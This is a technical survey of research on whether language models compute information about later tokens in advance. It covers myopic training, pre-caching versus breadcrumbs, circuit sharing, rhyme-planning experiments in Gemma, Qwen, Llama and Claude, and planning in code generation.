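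Some accepted drafts need no hidden states. Prompt lookup finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposes the tokens that followed it. Repetitive text helps it score higher, as it does any drafter. In the tests of untrained masks, prompt lookup reached an average acceptance length of 1.44 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.71 for two masks with the largest budget. In the tests of Suleymanzade and colleagues, it reached 3.3 on programming problems with the smaller Ouro model, compared with 7.2 for Floodgates.

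Training a separate network to draft tokens gives a larger speedup. EAGLE-3, one such network, takes 200 to 300 GPU-hours to train and made Llama 3.1 8B about 2.4 to 2.6 times as fast, while the untrained masks made it less than 1.4 times as fast. The same model checked the drafts in both cases, so the difference is not evidence about what its states contained.

Comparing drafters is more informative about what a model's states store when the drafters differ only in which states they read. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained two drafters with identical settings for the smaller Ouro model. One read the final-loop keys and values that the model had stored for earlier tokens, and the other read the first-loop ones. Across five benchmarks, the final-loop drafter produced 4.6 to 7.5 tokens per run, and the first-loop drafter produced 4.1 to 6.6. The later loops make the stored states more useful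 for drafting, but most drafts succeed without them.

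## Why next-token training leaves information about later tokens

A model's hidden states might contain information about later tokens because training rewards the model for computing it in advance, or the information might be a by-product of predicting the next token. Both seem to happen. In small models trained on ordinary text, most of the information that probes find is probably a by-product, but the evidence for this is indirect.

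### How a later loss changes an earlier state

In "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", the loss at "Garden" measures how well the model predicts "is", and the loss at "in" measures how well it predicts "New". The model predicts "New" partly by attending to its hidden states at "Garden", so "New" would get a higher probability if those states identified the city more clearly. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, traces the loss at "in" back to the states at "Garden". Training then changes the weights so that those states hold more information that helps predict "New", even if it doesn't help predict "is".

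Let $\mathcal{L}_t$ be the loss at position $t$, and let $\theta_t$ be the model's weights as it uses them at that position. The weights are the same everywhere, but labelling them by position splits the gradient of the total loss into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( \nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal{L}_t + \sum_{s>t} \nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal{L}_s \Big)$$

The term $\nabla_{\theta_t}\mathcal{L}_t$ improves the prediction at position $t$. The inner sum contains the losses at later positions, whose gradients can reach position $t$ only through attention. *AlphaToken* (2026) applies the same argument to fine-tuning on example responses and on human preferences, so initial training isn't the only stage that rewards computing information useful for later predictions.

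Training gives a model an incentive to prepare information that helps it predict later tokens, but no incentive to steer the text. Under teacher forcing, the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. The 2023 essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model therefore gains nothing by favouring a next token that would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

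Wu and colleagues use the term "pre-caching" when a model computes features for later positions, and "breadcrumbs" when features it computes for the next token also happen to help at those positions. A model can do both, with different features. Breadcrumbs don't reduce next-token accuracy, but pre-caching usually should reduce it somewhat, because it takes up capacity that the model could have used for the current prediction.

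It's often hard to tell which explanation fits a given feature. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites the finding that models retrieve facts about a subject, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, as soon as its name appears. The essay treats this as preparation, because the next token is almost certainly "is". But "The Eiffel Tower in Paris" is also a common phrase, so the location helps a little with the next token too.

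### Myopic training

To separate the explanations, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, in which the model attends to earlier hidden states as usual but backpropagation treats them as fixed inputs. The loss at each position can then improve the computation at that position, but it can't change earlier hidden states to make them more useful for later predictions.

Write $\mathcal{L}_t(\theta', \theta)$ for the loss at position $t$ when the model uses weights $\theta'$ at earlier positions and $\theta$ at position $t$. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises $\sum_t \mathcal{L}_t(\theta, \theta)$, so it takes into account how the weights affect both the past states and the present prediction. Myopic training looks for weights $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

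$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \mathcal{L}_t(\tilde\theta, \theta)$$

No other weights would predict the next token better, given the earlier states that $\tilde\theta$ produces. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the later-loss terms reaches such a solution, but the proof assumes that the loss surface has a single minimum, which isn't true for transformers.

The myopia gap is how much higher the loss is with myopic training than with ordinary training. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small. A large gap means the model does better when it can prepare for later tokens.

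A small gap doesn't prove that an ordinary model prepares little, however. The model might devote a lot of capacity to preparation and gain only slightly more at later positions than it loses at the current one. Wu and colleagues therefore also define the local myopia bonus, which measures how much an ordinary model with weights $\theta^*$ gives up on its current predictions:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \big[ \mathcal{L}_t(\theta^*, \theta^*) - \mathcal{L}_t(\theta^*, \theta) \big]$$

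To estimate it, they train a second model that takes the hidden states for all earlier tokens from the frozen ordinary model. This locally myopic model can use information the ordinary model prepared for later tokens, without having to prepare any itself.

### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation should clearly help. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It must output

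$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The current output never depends on the sine of the current number, but up to ten later outputs may. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in the first layer and add up the last ten in the second. If it didn't compute the sines in advance, it would have to compute all ten in a single layer.

The table gives the loss divided by $p$. For comparison, always answering zero scores 1.26.

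| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. In the ordinary model, linear probes could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of the previous ten numbers after the second layer. This is clear evidence that training can produce pre-caching, although the task can hardly be solved any other way.

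In a less artificial test, Wu and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got the whole answer right 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic model.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with extra zeros. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so a model could use those positions to work on the answer. More padding improved the ordinary model, which reached 99% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers when each was padded to ten digits. On the same pairs, the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% without padding to 5% with it. They suggest that training did not reward the myopic model for using the extra positions, and that the longer input also made the relevant digits harder to find.

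### GPT-2 and Pythia on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram (no access to earlier positions) | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 compared with the bigram model, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without preparing information for later tokens. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so any preparation the ordinary model does barely worsens its current predictions. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

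That seems right, but a gap of 0.12 isn't negligible. In experiments by Monea and colleagues, a standard transformer with 831 million parameters had a loss only 0.11 lower than one with 379 million. The training data were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

Wu and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken too much data, so they fine-tuned existing models on 10 million passages, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

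The size of the gap is hard to interpret. The models had already learned to pre-cache before myopic fine-tuning, and some of those features may have survived it, which would make the gap too small. But the myopic models had only 640 million tokens to learn to do without the features they lost, which could make the gap too large. The batch sizes also differed, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model received about 156,000 updates and the 70-million-parameter model about 20,000.

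*How LLMs are and are not myopic* offers some independent support for the trend. It describes informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training reduced performance only slightly in the smallest model and more in the larger ones. The essay gives no figures and cautions against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

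The 64-token passages are a more serious limitation. Training on them can't reward a feature that would first become useful 100 tokens later, so the experiments can't detect preparation over longer distances. Distant text does matter to language models. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) found that limiting a trained transformer to the nearest 64 positions raised its loss by 0.36. This figure probably overstates the value of distant text because the model had no chance to adapt to the limit, but it is still three times GPT-2's myopia gap.

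Wu and colleagues also compared the two parts of the gradient at saved checkpoints from the original training of Pythia-410M. The part from the current position's loss was always larger than the part from later losses. This is consistent with the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but it is weak evidence of how much the model ends up preparing for later tokens, since a small gradient in a consistent direction can have a large effect over a whole training run.

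### Circuit sharing

A hidden state can also contain a feature that is useful neither for the next token nor for later positions. Suppose a model needs to identify the city a text is about when it reaches "in". The weights that identify the city there also run at "Garden", "is" and "located", so those states may contain the city too, even if the model doesn't use it at those positions. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. Myopic training doesn't prevent circuit sharing, so Wu and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish it from breadcrumbs.

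To separate the sources, Rofin and colleagues pick a single hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ and sort the gradient by whether it passes through that state. Let $\mathcal{L}_s^{\mathrm{sg}}$ be the loss at position $s$ with backpropagation blocked at $h_{\ell,t}$. The predictions don't change, but the gradient now leaves out every path through that state. The three parts are

$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t^{\mathrm{sg}}$$

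$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{s>t} \big( \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_s - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_s^{\mathrm{sg}} \big)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_s \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_s^{\mathrm{sg}}$$

The full gradient is the sum of three parts. The direct part comes from the state's effect on the next-token prediction, and the pre-cached part comes from its effect on later predictions. The shared part is the gradient that reaches the weights without passing through the state.

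The next step is to find out which part taught the model a particular feature:

1. Train the model and fit a linear probe for the feature. The probe's weights give a direction $w$ in the hidden state.
2. Train the model again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, so that it follows the same path.
3. At each update, measure how far the feature still is from its final form, using $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot h_\theta - w \cdot h_{\theta^*}\big)^2$, where $\theta$ are the current weights and $\theta^*$ the final ones.
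4. Calculate how much each part of the gradient reduces $R$, and add up the results over the whole run.

Rofin and colleagues call these totals the influence of each part. A positive influence means that this part of the gradient helped form the feature. The method needs two full training runs, so they could use it only on small models.

### Toy tasks and Othello

Rofin and colleagues began with two toy tasks. In Majority, the model reads ten random tokens and must output the most common one. In Conditioned Majority, it must output the token that most often came right after "A". The natural solution to Conditioned Majority uses two layers, one to mark every token that follows an "A" and another to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help the model predict the next token while it is reading the random input.

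The researchers used myopic training to block pre-caching, and separate weights for the first ten positions and the rest to block circuit sharing. Probes were worst at detecting the features needed later when both were blocked, and allowing either one improved the results. All the models reached at least 96% accuracy on the first output token of Majority. On Conditioned Majority, the ordinary models reached at least 99%, but the myopic ones reached only 76%.

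With separate weights for the two phases, the influence scores clearly showed that pre-caching produced the marks in Conditioned Majority. The scores showed no clear pattern when the phases shared weights, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that the model had found a less robust shortcut.

They then turned to Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict the next move in randomly generated games and probed it for the state of each square. Some squares don't matter for the next move, because changing who owns the disc there would leave the same moves legal. Probes could still read these squares, though less well than the others. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient:

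| Part of the gradient | Squares that matter for the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't matter for the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. Pre-caching contributes something, but the midpoint of the interval for circuit sharing is more than three times that for pre-caching. Most of this seemingly useless information may therefore exist because the same weights run at every position. The results come from a single trained model and only the 16 central squares, and they varied a lot over the course of a game.

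### Why the TinyStories gap is so large

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, and they conclude that pre-caching is necessary for the task. The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. If the gap grows with model size, it should have been smaller than GPT-2's, because the model is far smaller, with four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers.

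The most likely reason is that the two groups block the gradient in different places. When a position attends to an earlier one, the model computes a key and a value by multiplying the earlier position's hidden state by two weight matrices. Wu and colleagues block the gradient at the hidden state, before this multiplication. Losses at later positions can't change the earlier state, but they can still train the key and value matrices, so the model can learn to find and use whatever the state happens to contain.

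Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after the multiplication. The key and value matrices then learn only from each position's attention to itself. The model gets almost no training in what to look for at earlier positions, so this version removes much more than preparation for later tokens.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well on myopic and ordinary TinyStories models, although the myopic models predicted much worse, as one would expect if the features were still there but the model had trouble using them from a distance. But the tests covered only 20 grammatical features and one other, so the myopic models may have lacked features that nobody probed for. The restriction may also have contributed to the myopic models' failure on Conditioned Majority, which requires selective attention. They solved Majority,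 which needs only an even average over all the tokens.

Some of the gap may also reflect how fast the models learn rather than how well they can eventually do, because the TinyStories models received 1,000 updates and GPT-2 about 9,000. Training the same model with both versions of the block would show how much each factor contributes. Until then, the 0.12 for GPT-2 is the better estimate of the benefit of pre-caching in a small model.

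Only one feature, how far through the original story a token was, seemed to depend on pre-caching. In the middle two layers, the pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than the direct influence. The model could plausibly prepare this information for later use, since many later predictions depend on whether a story is starting or ending, but it isn't a forecast of any particular token.

### Whether preparation interferes with prediction

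A model would gain nothing from computing features for the next token and for later positions separately if the same features were always best for both. Monea and colleagues tested whether separating them helps by adding a placeholder after every token. The model predicts the next token at the placeholder, while later positions mostly attend to the states at the real tokens. Later positions can attend to a placeholder only if it is among the 64 most recent positions.

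This lowered the loss at every size they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But the placeholder also gives the model an extra step of computation before each prediction. In a control version with the same extra step, the placeholder both made the prediction and stored the states for later positions. Separating these two functions lowered the loss by only 0.019 to 0.021 compared with this control, with no trend across a thirtyfold range of sizes.

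Preparation and prediction therefore seem to interfere with each other, but only slightly. The interference is about the same size as GPT-2's local myopia bonus of 0.02, though the setups differ enough that this could be a coincidence. The lack of a trend doesn't contradict the growing myopia gap in Pythia, because larger models could benefit more from preparation without more interference.

Kim used entirely separate weights for reading the text and predicting the next token. One stack of layers, the state tower, reads the text. Another, the prediction tower, attends to the state tower and predicts the next token. Linear probes for the next token had a loss of 4.8 to 5.4 at the top of the state tower, close to the 5.24 of a bigram model, compared with 3.5 to 3.7 at the top of the prediction tower. The probes also showed that the state tower kept the identity of the previous token, in most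 versions all the way to its last layer.

That record is useful for copying. If "Madison Square" appeared earlier in a text, a model that reads "Madison" again can look for a position whose previous token was "Madison" and copy the token there, "Square". Disabling the three attention heads in the state tower that attended most to the previous token raised the loss by 0.095 to 0.202 on tokens that could be copied this way. Disabling control heads raised it by at most 0.020.

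A model can thus prepare for later predictions by storing facts about earlier tokens rather than guesses about upcoming ones. Kim didn't probe for tokens at offset 2 or beyond, but a state that barely predicts the next token is unlikely to predict the ones after it well. Ordinary transformers may differ, because their hidden states have to both predict the next token and store information for later predictions.

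### Pre-cached features and look-ahead in Gemma 2

The most direct test of whether pre-caching explains what probes find comes from Rofin and colleagues. They used Gemma 2 2B, a model too large to retrain, so they had to estimate each feature's role from the finished model. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder for layer 15 and did the following for each one:

1. Find varied texts in which the feature is strongly active, and locate the token where it peaks.
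2. Set the feature to zero at that token, and run the model on the same text.
3. For each of the following tokens, measure how much the model's prediction changes. Let $D_j$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed predictions at offset $j$.
4. Divide the total change at later offsets by the change at offset 1, and average over the texts:

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j \ge 2} D_j}{D_1}$$

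The text stays fixed, so a change inside the model at one position can affect later predictions only through attention. A feature mostly affects the next token if its $Q$ is low and later tokens if it is high. Rofin and colleagues show that, near the finished model, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence.

Dropping features with little effect on any prediction left 14,565. Their values of $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. A feature for the article "An", which mainly restricts the next word, scored 0.011. A feature for class and method definitions in code scored highest. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were especially common at both extremes.

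To measure look-ahead, the researchers trained a linear map $W_j$ for each offset $j$ up to 6. The map turns a hidden state from layer 15 into an input for the model's own output head, as one of the linear readers in the Future Lens experiments does, but it is trained to predict the actual token in the text. The researchers then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in the hidden state to which $W_j$ responds most strongly, and measured how closely each feature lined up with them. A feature that the map relies on to predict later tokens should line up well with these directions.

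If look-ahead came mainly from pre-caching, features with a high $Q$ should contribute the most to it. Rofin and colleagues found a negative correlation at every offset, with the features that mattered most for later predictions contributing less to look-ahead than those that mattered most for the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

The result makes it less likely that pre-caching is the main source of look-ahead. It also fits Kim's finding that later positions rely partly on records of past tokens, since a feature that records past tokens would have a high $Q$ without helping to predict a specific later token. But "strong evidence" overstates the result, because each of the two measurements only loosely captures what it is meant to measure.

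$Q$ can be high because the next token was obvious. If the grammar of a programming language allows only one next token, removing a feature hardly changes that prediction, so $D_1$ is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large. Values in the thousands almost certainly arise this way. $Q$ also describes what a feature does in the trained model, not why the model learned it. The link to training influence assumes a small change to a model that fits its data perfectly, and setting a feature to zero where it peaks is a large change. $Q$ doesn't measure circuit sharing either.

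The alignment measure depends on how strongly the map responds to a feature's direction, but not on how often the feature is active or how much it varies, so a feature can align well and contribute little. Amplifying features with a high $Q$ also tends to make the model produce code. A map trained on a mixture of texts may give code features little weight whatever their role, but this can't be the whole explanation, because many code features have a low $Q$. Linear maps would also miss anything the model stores nonlinearly.

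The test also covers only one layer of one small model and offsets up to 6, and it measures $Q$ over only about ten tokens. Wu and colleagues found signs that pre-caching grows with scale, so a model with 70 billion parameters might behave differently.

Two experiments would be more convincing than a correlation. One would remove the features with the highest $Q$ and check whether the look-ahead maps get worse. The other would train the same maps on myopic and ordinary models. If breadcrumbs and circuit sharing explain look-ahead, probes should predict later tokens almost as well from a myopic model as from an ordinary one.

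Even a reliable negative correlation would describe only the general trend across thousands of features. A few features that help prepare specific later words, such as the rhyme at the end of a couplet, could be exceptions without noticeably changing the correlation.

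## Whether models use the future words that probes can read

To test whether a model uses the future words that probes can read, researchers often study one distant word rather than the next few tokens, because a word chosen in advance may also have shaped the words before it.

Rhyming couplets are the usual test. In an example from Ma and Rui, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the second is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". If each word is one token, "night" is the eighth token after the line break.

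### One distant word without the words between

The first line restricts how the second can end but leaves the rest of it open. Suppose a model could write any of 1,000 equally likely second lines, and 400 of them end in "night". The probability that the last word is "night" is then 40%, although each line has a probability of only 0.1%. The tokens in between might be almost unpredictable, so a hidden state can hold good information about a word eight tokens away and very little about the seven before it.

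The couplet probes also have an easier target than probes for a fixed offset. They predict the last word of the line wherever it falls, so they don't have to predict the line's length.

### Probes at the line break

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects, removed the second lines, and had each model write new ones by greedy decoding. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position to predict the rhyme word the model wrote. The positions included the last word of the first line, the line break and the first few tokens of the second line. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing.

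The probes at the line break were much more accurate than those at later positions, even though the later positions are closer to the rhyme. They were also far more accurate than the offset-8 probes on general text. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token of the second line grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Among the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, only the largest in each family had a clear gap.

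Each gap is taken from the layer where it is largest, so chance inflates it somewhat, particularly with only 200 test couplets. That might explain part of the 0.11 gap but not the 0.38 gap.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. If the state at the line break merely identifies the word "fright", a probe can learn from its training couplets that "night" is a common rhyme for it, even if the model hasn't selected "night". Ma and Rui also point out that if the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word, its state will contain information about that word whether or not later positions use that information.

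### Replacing the state at the line break

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts. The two first lines in each pair end in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". Both prompts continue with the same three words of the second line. The procedure for one pair is as follows:

1. Run the model on "She felt a sudden sense of fear, and hoped that", and save the hidden state at the line break after a given layer.
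2. Run it on the version with "fright", and replace the state at the line break with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish the line, and check whether it rhymes with "fear".

They drew 20 samples per pair at each layer, and ran the same test on the last word of the first line.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, about where patching the line break began to work. The line-break patch was most effective at layer 33, where 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which the model moves the rhyme information from the last word to the line break and later positions read it there.

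Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff. Patching the last word changed their rhymes, but patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. They also replaced the states at all layers of a position at once:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
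| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes can read the rhyme at the line break in the three largest models, but only Gemma-3-27B clearly uses it there. The other two probably get the rhyme from the end of the first line when they predict the rhyming word.

Five pairs is a small sample, and the success rate for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the models differ. Ma and Rui calculated the average difference between hidden states for two rhyme sounds, using 100 lines for each sound, and added it to the hidden state during generation. Adding it at the line break in Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40. It had no detectable effect at the line break in the other two models.

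Size alone doesn't explain the handoff, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and doesn't have it. Ma and Rui don't determine what makes the Gemma model different.

### Five attention heads

Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which separately weight the earlier positions they take information from. To find the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked those in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the line's last word. The top three put at least 95% of their attention on that word.

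They first replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads at the line break with those from a run on the other prompt. Replacing up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

They then tested how the last word affects the rhyme through these heads alone. In one run, they changed only the state at the last word and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. In a second run, on the original prompt, they inserted only those recorded outputs. With five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, this produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

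The 90% figure is imprecise because it comes from the same five pairs and because Ma and Rui chose the number of heads that worked best. The route is still well supported, since the heads attend to the right word and the controls didn't produce the effect.

### Different definitions of planning

These experiments test whether the rhyme at the end of the line depends on the state at the line break. They can't show whether the rhyme shapes the rest of the line, because the prompts supply the first three words and the score counts only the ending. A model could store the sound at the line break and use it only to choose the last word.

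Researchers set different requirements for what counts as planning:

| Work | Effect on the later word | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Replacing a state redirects the rhyme | No requirement |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a specific word or concept at offset 2 or more | It also causes a context that suits that word |
| *What's the plan?* | An early representation influences the later word | The words in between make the later word more likely |
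| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature removes the later word | The next token and at least one other token in between change |

Ma and Rui call a position that passes their test a "causally active planning site". Hanna and Ameisen would call the same result forward planning. They also require backward planning, in which the model works back from the later word to prepare the text before it. Under Nainani and colleagues' criterion, the earlier words must change but need not suit the later word better.

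### Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for both kinds of planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how the model, given a first line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers broke the model's computation into about 30 million features. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

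Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" suits a rabbit but not a habit. In a test on 25 poems, injecting features for a chosen word at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the time.

The suppression test is better evidence that the model plans on its own, because it removes a word the model had already represented. The injection test shows that the model can write towards a word researchers inserted. Jacopin notes that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems. The researchers suggest that their tools may have missed some features, or that the model may not always plan. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, outside researchers can't repeat the full experiment.

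Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In 703 of 720 samples, injecting a word's features at the line break made that word the first word of the new line but left the rhyme six words later unchanged. These features directly promote a word, so they may have been unsuitable for storing a word for later.

Another of Jacopin's tests replaced the complete state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that called for a different rhyme, so it didn't depend on finding the right features. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Claude result applies, not refuting it. Ma and Rui likewise found little or no effect at the line break in small models.

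### Steering 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism in them. They generated 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, and used 85 of them to calculate a steering vector for each pair of sounds $a$ and $b$:

$$v_\ell^{(a \to b)} = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_\ell^{(b)} - \bar h_\ell^{(a)}\big)$$

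Here $\bar h_\ell^{(a)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and a chosen position, averaged over lines ending in sound $a$. They added the vector to the state at that one position while the model wrote the second line, using the layer and position that worked best. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model. Maar and colleagues count this as evidence of forward planning, but it is weak. A model that selects a rhyme only at the end of the second line, based on the last word of the first, would also respond to this steering. In early layers, the vector may simply have the same effect as replacing that word. Steering on the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, which fits the results of Ma and Rui.

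Their test for backward planning is more informative. They take a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove its last word, and ask the model to complete it without seeing the first line. If the model had prepared for the rhyme when writing the line, the completion should have the right sound more often than chance, and it did in all 23 models. Lines written while steering the model toward a new rhyme were completed with the new sound about as often as ordinary lines were completed with their original sound.

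The words in the second line help set up the rhyme, but the test can't show how early this begins. Steering one line from "brick" towards "pain" changed the ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Once the model has written "sun and", "rain" is easy to predict, so a choice made two or three tokens before the end would be enough to pass the test.

Evidence from Gemma 2 9B also suggests that much of the preparation happens late. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the prediction only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, replacing only these two heads' outputs with their outputs from steered runs reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

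These models also seem better at preparing a rhyme sound than a specific word. For a first line ending in "tight", Maar and colleagues tried to steer the rhyme towards "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than steering towards a whole rhyme family.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen found clear backward planning over a much shorter distance. They gave Qwen3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Of the 458 descriptions, 105 required "an". The two smallest models always produced "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly produced "an" more than 80% of the time.

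They traced the model's computation with transcoders, networks that replace parts of each layer with features that are easier to interpret. At the word "is", features for "accountant" were already active and strengthened other features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. When the model failed to choose "an", multiplying the noun features by five often corrected the mistake, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

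The noun features might have promoted "an" directly because their vectors resemble that word's vector in the output head. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while keeping all the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, probably including those that promote "an".

A similar task requires choosing between "is" and "are" before a number. Small Qwen3 models represented the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". In a related test, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model begin with "is" in 93% of samples and give "1" in 58%. Putting "is" into the prompt without steering never produced "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb.

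These cases satisfy both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but the planned word is only at offset 2.

### Couplets in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning over a whole line. They generated 985 first lines and had Qwen3 models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

In the larger models, most of the second line seemed to involve little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to attend to the end of the first line. The model retrieved the rhyme sound from there in time to select the last word.

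At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and amplified those for another. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40% of the new lines ended with the new rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one and had the steered model finish each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the steered line did not seem to lead up to that rhyme any better than the original did.

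That test may be insensitive, because the steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme whatever words precede it. A comparison without steering gives weak evidence of some preparation for the rhyme. The models produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original lines but only about 60% after the steered ones. Hanna and Ameisen discount much of this drop because they had selected only couplets that the models originally rhymed correctly.

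This difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement about Qwen3. Maar and colleagues remove the first line before asking for the last word, so even a little preparation in the second line can affect the score. Both sets of results are consistent with a model that mostly improvises and prepares the rhyme over the last few words.

Hanna and Ameisen also found direct signs of this short-range planning. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the phrase "in the night". When they amplified such features while the model continued children's stories, it sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, at most about 10% of outputs made sense, contained the chosen word and had wording adapted to it.

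### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their criterion to Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders. They first gave the model the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met the criterion. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised. However, one poem is little evidence of how the model writes couplets in general.

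They then examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead and sorted the pairs incorrectly.

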